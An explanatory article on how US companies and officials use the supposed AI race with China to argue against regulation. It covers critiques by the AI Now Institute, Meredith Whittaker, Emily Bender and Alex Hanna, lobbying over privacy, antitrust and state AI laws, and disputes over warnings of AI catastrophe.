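# The "AI race" as an argument against regulation: the critique by the AI Now Institute, Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender

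## Who makes the argument and what it says

The "AI race" is a contest, chiefly between the United States and China, to develop and use artificial intelligence first. Many American executives and officials describe AI policy in these terms, and some make the race argument, which is that the United States must not slow or restrict its AI companies, because China would then overtake it. Since 2019 a group of researchers and advocates has criticized this argument as a story that benefits the companies it protects from regulation. They say it makes rapid development seem inevitable and regulation seem like surrender.

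### The critics

Much of the critique comes from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York. Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford founded it at New York University, which celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. It grew out of a 2016 White House symposium on the near-term effects of AI on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, according to Wikiwand's *AI Now Institute*. Both founders also worked in the industry at the time, and the title page of *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) still listed Google and Microsoft Research as their second affiliations.

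The AI Now Institute has been independent since mid-2022. It takes no money from corporate donors and relies on foundation grants. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation among its funders. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the institute as co-executive directors. Its staff research surveillance, corporate concentration and the lack of public accountability in AI, and present their published findings to lawmakers and regulators. In 2021 its leaders became advisers to the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency.

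Whittaker left Google in 2019 after helping to organise a staff walkout. She is now president of Signal, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app, and remains AI Now's chief advisor. Two other critics, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, come from outside the institute. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, best known for a 2021 paper that compared language models to "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. Hanna is a sociologist who once worked on Google's ethical AI team and is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they divide AI enthusiasts into "boosters", who promise that AI will bring abundance, and "doomers", who warn that it may end humanity. Many in the second group consider the label an insult. Bender and Hanna think both groups exaggerate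 what the technology can do, so they apply the critique to warnings of catastrophe as well as to talk of a race.

All these people work in AI ethics, a tradition of research and advocacy concerned mainly with harms AI already causes, such as hiring tools that discriminate, cameras that track people through a city, and a few firms owning the computing power everyone else has to rent. Researchers in a different field, existential risk, study the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They reason largely about systems more capable than today's, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. The two camps have quarrelled for years over attention and money. Both usually want more regulation than exists, but the race argument has divided the existential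 risk camp, because some of the people most worried about AGI have also urged the United States to reach it before China does.

### Where the race argument came from

American fears of losing such a race date from 2017. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI strategy, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) put into English by 1 August. As China Justice Observer (2017) summarised the strategy's targets, China would keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and be generally world-leading in theory, technology and application by 2030. The last target caught attention abroad. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, quoted its wording as the "world's primary AI innovation center".

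Eric Schmidt discussed the plan that November at a Washington conference held by the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. Schmidt had run Google and was then executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. He also chaired an outside board that advised the Pentagon on technology. He told the conference that the Chinese would have caught up with the Americans by 2020, would be better than them by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

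This was Schmidt's paraphrase of the Chinese plan, as the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017) shows, though people often repeat it as his own forecast. The paraphrase was loose, because the plan's 2025 target concerns breakthroughs in theory and doesn't mention beating the United States. When an audience member later asked for his own view, Schmidt said he assumed that the American lead would last another five years and that China might catch up by the end of that period, but he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. Defense One's report made a stronger claim in its headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Its reporter did note that Schmidt disliked the term "arms race", partly because it treats AI as a weapon.

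Schmidt also wanted different things in 2017 than later proponents of the race argument did. He asked for a national strategy, more public money for research and easier immigration for foreign computer scientists, and he compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. He was arguing for industrial policy, meaning government support for a chosen industry, and did not ask the government to leave AI companies alone. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the idea, traces the turn against regulation to Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, in which the Facebook chief warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

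In 2018 Congress gave the race story an official platform by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Fortune (2020) described how Schmidt and several politicians used fear of China to press for more federal AI money, and pointed out that he still had a very large holding in Alphabet and had invested in AI start-ups. In its 2021 final report, the commission asked for more research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

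The commission closed on 1 October 2021. That same month Schmidt and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, a former national security official, started the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body with much the same goals. They modelled it on a 1950s Rockefeller study project about the Cold War. In a 2023 analysis of the race story, the AI Now Institute called this succession "seamless". The analysis also picks out a recommendation in the Project's September 2022 report that the United States distance itself from the European Union's plan to regulate AI and prefer "non-regulatory approaches to governance". Schmidt chaired the Project, but his speech five years earlier had not included this conclusion about law. AI Now complained that the Project never explained what such approaches would be.

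### The first objections

Whittaker made the best-known early objection in a few sentences to Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. Roose was writing about executives who had begun to present their companies as patriotic defenses against China while investigators and presidential candidates talked of breaking those companies up. Whittaker told him that the China story was "a really convenient narrative". She said it drew on nationalism and on a red scare that had worked before, and that it implied regulation, accountability or a pause to consider ethics would get in the way of "winning". The column was out by 13 August 2019, when the blogger pbokelly (2019) excerpted it in *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*. Low (2019) reposted it at length a day later in *The Phony, Self-Serving Patriots of Silicon Valley*.

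Roose gave historical precedents. In the 1980s and 1990s, defenders of IBM and Microsoft argued that the companies' monopolistic conduct was necessary to hold off Japanese rivals. During the Second World War, the Hollywood studios delayed a federal antitrust case, in part by helping the military. These precedents show that the argument depends little on AI or China.

Others were making related complaints at the time. Three weeks earlier, an essay in The Intercept (2019) had asked what the United States was supposed to beat China at, and objected that a race with an undefined finish leaves no time to ask whether the technology is worth having. In December, the AI Now 2019 Report described the "AI arms race" as an increasingly common way of seeing the subject, and named the technology industry and the defence establishment as its loudest proponents. The same month, Pascal and Hwang (2019) took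 a more moderate line in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. They accepted that Schmidt's commission and the presidential candidate Andrew Yang were right to worry about China, but disagreed with the remedy and recommended a mixture of competition and cooperation.

AI Now set out its position at greater length in *China in Global Tech Discourse*, published in May 2021. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak argued that the arms-race framing justifies the growth of large technology companies and serves as a defence against calls for restraint. They wanted to hold both Chinese and American actors to account for rights violations, and complained that debates over which state's abuses are worse tend to produce no accountability for either. Such debates also leave out the Chinese public, including gig workers protesting about their conditions and residents objecting to facial recognition in their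 housing compounds. The three writers said they wanted to separate "legitimate concerns from ungrounded bluster".

Shazeda Ahmed, a specialist on China's technology industry and one of the essay's three authors, made the same concession later that year in an interview with The Markup. She did not think the security concerns behind the idea of a technological cold war were "all completely made up". But she rejected the idea itself and warned that governments and companies on both sides could bring such a war about by acting as though it had begun.

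### The argument, step by step

Few people state the race argument in full. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulation slows AI companies.
2. If American companies slow down, they lose the lead to China.
3. Losing the lead would be a disaster.
4. So the United States should not regulate its AI companies.

The three premises aren't enough to support the conclusion, because regulation also has benefits. Let *B* be the harm that a rule would prevent, *L* the loss if China took the lead, and Δ*p* the amount by which the rule raises the probability of China taking the lead. The argument defeats the rule only if Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *B*. Its supporters usually focus on *L*. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation that Transformer quotes, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If *L* is large enough,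 even a tiny Δ*p* will outweigh almost any benefit, and the argument then counts against every rule alike. But Δ*p* varies a great deal between rules, and for some it may be zero. A consent requirement for facial recognition can hardly have the same effect on a national lead as a ban on training large models, and a general warning about China doesn't distinguish between them.

The first premise has a similar weakness, because some rules might speed a country up. Schmidt's own commission found that the concentration of AI in a few large firms threatened American competitiveness, because start-ups had "narrowing paths to growth". If so, a well-aimed antitrust case could widen the American lead.

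An obvious reply to the race argument is that if a technology is harmful, perhaps nobody should build it, and coming second is no loss. The race argument then needs a further assumption, the inevitability claim, which is that the technology will exist whatever anyone decides and the only choice left is who builds it. The Intercept essay, which ZNetwork also carried, attributes this claim to Facebook and Google, which warned that if the law limited what they could build, Chinese engineers would get there first. A listener who accepts the claim will conclude that restraint prevents no harm and only hands the harmful technology to a worse owner.

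Ahmed's example was autonomous weapons. She said the belief that China's military will soon have better ones was keeping Americans from discussing whether they wanted such weapons at all. The inevitability claim is a prediction about what other people will choose, and their choices may depend in part on what the United States does. One can make the race argument for an ordinary useful product without the inevitability claim, since falling behind in something useful is a loss in any case. The claim matters most for the applications that AI ethics researchers most want to restrict.

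### Three claims that the critics often make together

When Whittaker called the story convenient, she was talking about who gains from it. Critics who say that interested parties use the race argument often add, sometimes in the same paragraph, that it changes policy and that it is false. Each of these three claims could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Speeches, filings and advertisements are enough to show that companies use the argument. Showing that it changes policy is harder, because lawmakers may have worried about China anyway. In Roose's column, for example, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, said the risk of losing ground to China worried him, though he had called for tighter regulation of technology companies. If Khanna later softened a bill, it would be difficult to say how much lobbyists had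 influenced him. Lobbying records also can't show whether the argument is false, because that depends on China's aims and on how particular rules affect particular companies.

A company's warning about China is not false just because the company profits from it. But if the company would profit from the warning, and so give it, whether or not the danger were real, hearing it gives a listener no reason to think the danger is larger or smaller. The profit motive is therefore a reason to look for evidence that does not come from the company.

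That search turned out differently in two episodes from 2017. Schmidt had a fortune in Alphabet shares when he told Washington about China's plan. He described the plan in sharper terms than its text used, but the plan was real, and anyone could read the 2030 target in translation. The same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Both men had something to gain, so the two cases differ in what an outsider could check rather than in the speakers' interests.

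The same rule applies to the critics. Foundations pay AI Now to press for public oversight of AI companies, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. Readers may want to know this, but it is no reason to think that AI Now or Transformer is wrong about the race argument.

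## How competition with China is used in lobbying

American technology companies and their trade groups have used the race argument against privacy law, antitrust bills and AI safety rules. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) is the largest early collection of examples, organised by policy area. AI Now claimed that a "sporadic talking point" had become a settled position, backed by organisations and legislation.

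### Privacy

In the privacy debate, companies contrast American limits on the use of personal data with the freedom that Chinese firms supposedly enjoy. AI Now's main example is Zuckerberg's 2018 warning about facial recognition, which it presents as an attack on consent requirements. That paraphrase is inaccurate. According to the hearing transcript, Zuckerberg said that companies should obtain "special consent" for sensitive features such as face recognition. He cited China as a reason to keep the rules light, arguing that Americans still had to be able to innovate in those areas or they would fall behind.

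Four years later a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to a proposed federal privacy law, arguing that the US was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". AI Now replied that China has rules of its own. It has a substantial body of data protection law, while the United States has no general federal privacy statute. The scholars AI Now relies on don't claim that the Chinese rules are adequate or that officials reliably enforce them.

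AI Now also disputes the idea that Chinese companies benefit from a public that cares less about privacy. It quotes Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former technology executive, who said that Chinese users tend to be more willing to trade privacy for convenience. But in the fuller quotation, which AI Now prints in a footnote, Lee added that China punishes people who sell users' data, probably more severely than the United States or Europe does.

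### The antitrust bills of 2021

A photographer photographed the notes Zuckerberg took into the 2018 hearing. If a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, he was prepared to answer that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, made the same point in public a year later.

The argument got its first big test in June 2021, when House members introduced a package of bills aimed at the largest platforms. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have let the government force a platform's owner to give up businesses that competed with the platform's users. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have blocked most acquisitions by these companies. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped them from favouring their own products, and the ACCESS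 Act would have required them to open their services to rivals and let users take their data elsewhere.

That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper arguing that the bills would endanger national security. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, CCIA warned that forced data sharing could expose American data to misuse, and that the companies would find it harder to resist attacks or help the police. These claims could be true even if there were no race. CCIA also made the race argument itself, saying that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not foreign rivals, which would undermine "U.S. tech leadership".

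On 15 September twelve former security officials, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta and former director of national intelligence Dan Coats, sent House leaders a letter with similar wording. According to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021), the officials asked Congress to pause the bills and consider how breaking up technology companies could harm the United States in its competition with China. CCIA promoted the letter the same day on its blog, Project DISCO. *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021) quoted the officials' warning that the bills would put sensitive American data "in the hands of Beijing".

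A week later Politico reported that all twelve signatories had financial ties to large technology companies. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which quoted the finding, Politico counted signatories who had either worked with the companies directly or served with an organisation that took their money. That test is broad enough to include a retired official with an unpaid fellowship at a think tank that accepts a grant from Google, and many other people in Washington's security establishment. The finding shows that Congress was not hearing from disinterested experts, but not that CCIA wrote the letter or that anyone paid for a signature. The similar wording and same-day promotion do make some coordination likely.

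Opponents quickly replied in a letter of 12 October to the same House leaders, published by the American Economic Liberties Project (2021). They objected that the officials wanted the government to protect domestic monopolists as "national champions". The EFF, a digital rights group, called the officials' argument spurious, because a monopolist has little reason to innovate. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that China was regulating its own platforms. The News Media Alliance, which represents news publishers who were themselves in dispute with the American platforms, reported his reply in *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*.

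AI Now makes Wheeler's point too, citing Beijing's antitrust actions against Alibaba and Tencent. It also notes that President Biden had already rejected the lobbyists' argument. His executive order on competition, signed two months before CCIA's paper, said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home and not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The Chinese example is harder to interpret. AI Now acknowledges the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's view that Beijing used antitrust cases to push its companies towards the government's industrial goals. If so, China regulated its giants partly to compete, and an American antitrust case would have no such purpose.

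Former officials revived the security argument the following spring. Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary and a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, was among those who called for a national security review of the technology bills (Paul, Weiss, 2022). They warned that requiring platforms to give rivals access would "provide an open door for foreign adversaries". None of the four bills became law.

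### "AI arms race 2.0"

In these early disputes, companies asked the government to leave them alone. AI Now noticed in 2023 that people were also using the race to justify spending. Its example was the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power and data for researchers. The designers said the pool would "democratize" AI, but their plan relied on partnerships with private firms. The government would probably have rented the computing power from the cloud companies whose dominance the pool was meant to reduce.

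The phrase "AI arms race 2.0" comes from the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025). It describes how companies now use competition with China to win government support as well as to avoid rules. By then, the Department of Energy had selected sixteen federal sites for rapid data-centre construction, and President Trump had signed an order to expand coal mining, citing the electricity that data centres need. Fossil fuel companies and technology lobbyists had jointly told Congress that American leadership in innovation depended on easier building permits. OpenAI had argued that the right to train AI on copyrighted work was a matter of national security.

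Military contractors have also invoked competition with China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, according to Transformer. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It is unclear how much of that rise the warnings caused, since the military had growing uses for software and would have bought more of it anyway.

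AI Now stresses that moving from exemption to support gives a government a stake in the companies' success. Once it has put land, power and contracts behind a few companies, they become "too strategically important" to fail, and a regulator who later wants to restrain them will be working against the government's own investment.

The Biden administration also used the race to justify export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. AI Now concedes that these controls closed off a large market and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Companies disagree about what the race requires. At an event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, replied that the most advanced chips should stay under control but that it was also good to spread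 American technology abroad, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported. Nvidia goes further than Su and argues that America wins by sharing its technology.

Anthropic, Nvidia and AMD all want to beat China, and each favours the policy that suits its business. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia and AMD sell chips and want Chinese customers. This is consistent with AI Now's view that firms use the race for their own ends. But the claim that the race argument serves AI companies is too broad, because a government that takes the race seriously can badly hurt some of them.

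### From SB 1047 to the fight over state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now describes a broader retreat from AI companies' earlier support for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support.

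Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored how risky their uses were. Eight Democratic members of Congress had also written to him opposing the bill, and the passage AI Now quotes from their letter is about "the innovation economy of California". The campaign against the bill did use the race argument, but worries about jobs and investment in the state may have been enough to lead to the veto.

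OpenAI used the argument more systematically in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In a history of the race story for Transformer, based on a paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, Yi-Ling Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found it invoked in every policy proposal. The proposals included faster data-centre construction, more use of AI by government and weaker copyright limits on training data.

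OpenAI also complained to the White House that state AI laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security. Google went further and asked for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law review article, collects the companies' submissions. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

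On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's chief advocate in the Senate, had said when announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

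The race argument had persuaded more senators than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it, partly over protections for children and musicians. After that the ban had no chance, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Still, the vote was a clear defeat for the proposal that AI companies had tied most closely to competition with China.

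Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, but failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order alone cannot override state law. Meanwhile, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December.

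The industry also spends money on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums). Transformer reported that it had raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs. It also funds the American Edge Project, which bought Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race. The project's head has warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

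### Whether the argument changes policy

Companies clearly use the race argument. AI Now and Abiri also claim that it has weakened regulation, but their evidence for this is thinner. As evidence that the argument's influence is growing, AI Now offers a timeline of events. People who compile such a timeline look for statements about China and have no reason to record lobbying that doesn't mention it, so the timeline can't show what share of lobbying uses the argument or whether that share has risen.

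The 2023 chapter also contains small errors. It cites Politico's report on the twelve officials under the title and date of a different article, although the link is correct. It dates the final report of Eric Schmidt's AI commission to 2022 in the text and 2021 in the notes. It also identifies one of the bills in CCIA's September 2021 paper by the number of a Senate version introduced the following month. These errors don't weaken AI Now's case, but they and the Zuckerberg example suggest that anyone quoting from the chapter should check the original sources.

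Better evidence of influence comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses tied unrestricted AI development to American values and to hostility with China, and a number of senators then took up the connection. This traces the idea from lobbyists to lawmakers, but it doesn't show that the idea changed any votes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison makes influence plausible but can't establish how much the lobbying had in any particular policy fight.

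The apparent victories all have other possible causes. Congress never passed the privacy bill that the Chamber of Commerce opposed, but Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had objected that it would weaken California's own privacy law. Some of the richest companies in the world opposed the antitrust bills, and they had plenty of money and many other arguments. The defeats show that the race argument does not always succeed. Lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany heard it repeatedly and regulated anyway, and the Senate heard it repeatedly and refused to stop states from regulating. The argument may still have made the laws that passed narrower. For example, SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 did.

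Public opinion doesn't explain the victories very well either. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used a different question and found less enthusiasm, with 43 percent calling leadership extremely or very important and 22 percent saying it mattered little or not at all. Three times as many Pew respondents thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

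Neither survey asked people to choose between leadership and regulation. The polling firm Change Research did in April 2026, and a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. More Republicans chose regulation than opposed it. Tom Swartz noted in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that an earlier survey by the firm had also found majority support for keeping the American lead. Voters seem to want both but to rank safety higher when they have to choose. However, the poll posed an abstract choice with no consequences for respondents, and voters who have seen months of advertising about China might answer differently.

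An experiment could test this by showing the race argument to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone about regulation, but none appears to have been published. The closest is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of American attitudes to AI by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Some respondents read a short article in which a national security official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. This article did little to change their views on military spending or on cooperation with China. A different article, which quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could end in catastrophic war, cut support for more military AI investment by 27 percent.

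Respondents were not asked about regulation, and the null result for the "stay ahead" article is also weaker than it looks for another reason. Everyone, even the comparison group, which read no article, first saw a statement that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The experiment could therefore measure only the added effect of an official's endorsement.

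## How predictions of all-powerful AI are said to strengthen companies

In the GovAI experiment, an article quoting Elon Musk's warning of a catastrophic AI war made Americans less willing to fund military AI. Critics in AI ethics nonetheless think that warnings of catastrophe and promises of AGI both help the companies that build the technology, by making their product seem enormously powerful.

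Whittaker made part of this case before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 Eric Schmidt published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. Whittaker and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman reviewed it in "The Myth of Artificial Intelligence" (The American Prospect, 2021). They objected that the book presented AI "as an entity, as superhuman, and as inevitable" and left out the workers who sustain the systems and the companies that profit from them. Schmidt and his co-authors had warned that attempts to halt AI would "merely cede the future" to braver people. Whittaker and Suchman replied that AI is not inevitable. They thought the book insisted that it was because the public had started to reject some uses of AI, such as facial recognition, and the companies' growth projections depended on public acceptance.

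### From a warning to a reason to race

Bender and Hanna extended the critique to people who fear AI. In the KQED podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that doomers believe AI is real, imminent, inevitable and about to kill everyone, while boosters believe the same except that it will solve everyone's problems. Bender's point is that people who warn that AI could kill us all are also presenting it as powerful.

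In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy, and say that this way of talking makes the people who build AI look powerful, "if not godlike". They contrast this talk with the case of Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police arrested her after a facial recognition system matched her to a car thief, and held her for eleven hours while she was eight months pregnant.

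In its 2025 chapter on AGI, the AI Now Institute argues that as long as AGI is always said to be close, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres, which strengthens the few firms that already own the computing power. AI Now points out that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme did not meet its own goals.

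That precedent shows that a government can overspend when someone makes it a grand promise and points to a foreign rival, but not that warnings of doom help sell anything. AI Now bases that claim on the "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. On this account, people who hear that AI is dangerous become keener to use it. This is possible, but AI Now gives no figures on sales or adoption, and a warning could just as well put off customers or prompt regulators to act.

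AI Now's chapter calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Because AGI will supposedly transform medicine, schooling and work, the people who build it look like experts on all of these, and nurses or parents who want a say in how AI is used around them lose standing. A footnote gives the example of researchers who announced in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work. O’Sullivan adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that warnings of catastrophe cast executives as "humanity's reluctant guardians", the only people who understand the danger well enough to manage it.

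Governments that accept these guardians may then write policy around their concerns. In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna complained that AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and left with "toothless voluntary commitments" that contained hints of apocalyptic threats. O'Sullivan cites Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful duties on developers of very large models, including future ones, and the British government's task force, which was mainly concerned with extreme risks.

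These are two separate complaints. O'Sullivan is right that officials gave future systems a lot of attention. The evidence is mixed for the charge that talk of catastrophe produces soft, industry-led oversight. That charge fits the 2023 commitments well, but the later executive order required the largest developers to share technical information with the government, and California's SB 1047, which safety advocates backed and much of the industry fought, would have made testing compulsory.

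AI Now argues that existential risk warnings reinforce the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. O'Sullivan describes the same reasoning inside companies: if a less careful rival will build AGI anyway, a careful company should hurry, and caution would be reckless.

A warning of extinction gives people a reason to race if they believe that AGI will be deadly in Chinese hands and safe in American ones. It gives them no such reason if they believe that nobody knows how to control AGI, because a safety rule might then prevent the catastrophe that the race is supposed to avert. AI Now treats these two beliefs, which support opposite policies, as though they had the same implications.

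### The reply to the pause letter

The critics' best-known clash with people who wanted to slow AI down came in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people, including Musk, signed it within days. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and Bender and three of her co-authors, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected publicly.

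They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed the useful parts. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that harms follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's narrative benefited FLI's supporters, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

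Musk founded his own AI company that year, so Mitchell's suspicion is reasonable in his case. It is harder to extend to the letter as a whole, because the signatories asked the leading laboratories to stop doing what they were most eager to do, and a pause would have cost those laboratories money. The four authors' point about responsibility is a better argument, and it holds whatever the signatories' motives were. A letter about what "powerful digital minds" might do leaves out who is building them and who could be held responsible for the result.

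### Where Bender and Whittaker differ

Bender and Whittaker often appear together as critics of AI hype, but they rely on different premises. Bender's argument starts with linguistics. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says that none of the technologies sold as AI live up to the claims made for them, and she calls chatbots a "parlor trick". When people read fluent text, they automatically imagine a mind behind it. They did so even with ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that turned its users' statements into questions. In her view, modern language models are far more complex but still only manipulate the form of language, and claims that they reason rest on tests that don't measure reasoning.

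Whittaker's argument is mainly about ownership. In the 2021 essay, Whittaker and Suchman attributed the previous decade's advances chiefly to data and computing power held by a few large companies; the algorithms were mostly old. Whittaker has held this view since. Nordot quotes her as saying that AI is "derivative of centralized corporate power and control", and that people should worry about a handful of profit-driven corporations making decisions with such large social consequences. In a Slate interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she described AI as statistical systems trained on data that companies had gathered through surveillance. According to Time's *Meredith Whittaker*, she advised the Federal Trade Commission on the link between corporate concentration and AI harms.

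Whittaker and Bender differ in emphasis. Whittaker and Suchman also called AI brittle and biased, and Bender devotes a section of her article to centralised power, where she lists appeals to an arms race with China as one way states use AI to compete for that power. When the pause letter came out, Bender wrote on Twitter that the risks had never been about "too powerful AI" but about the concentration of power in people's hands, among other harms. But if the technology turned out to be highly capable, Bender would have to give up a central premise, while Whittaker could keep nearly all of her argument.

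Both have dismissed warnings of extinction. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI might learn to destroy humanity, Whittaker told Fast Company that his alarm distracted from more pressing threats. El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026), a profile published in October, describes her as still questioning apocalyptic predictions and worrying instead about the negligent use of AI.

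### People who warn of catastrophe and oppose the race

Hinton is an awkward case for the critique because he gave up a job at an AI company to criticise what such companies were building. AI Now answers that its argument concerns the effects of such warnings, and it cites Hinton when it says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. A sincere person can help a company without meaning to, but the critics need evidence that the warnings did help and can't settle the matter by pointing to who profits.

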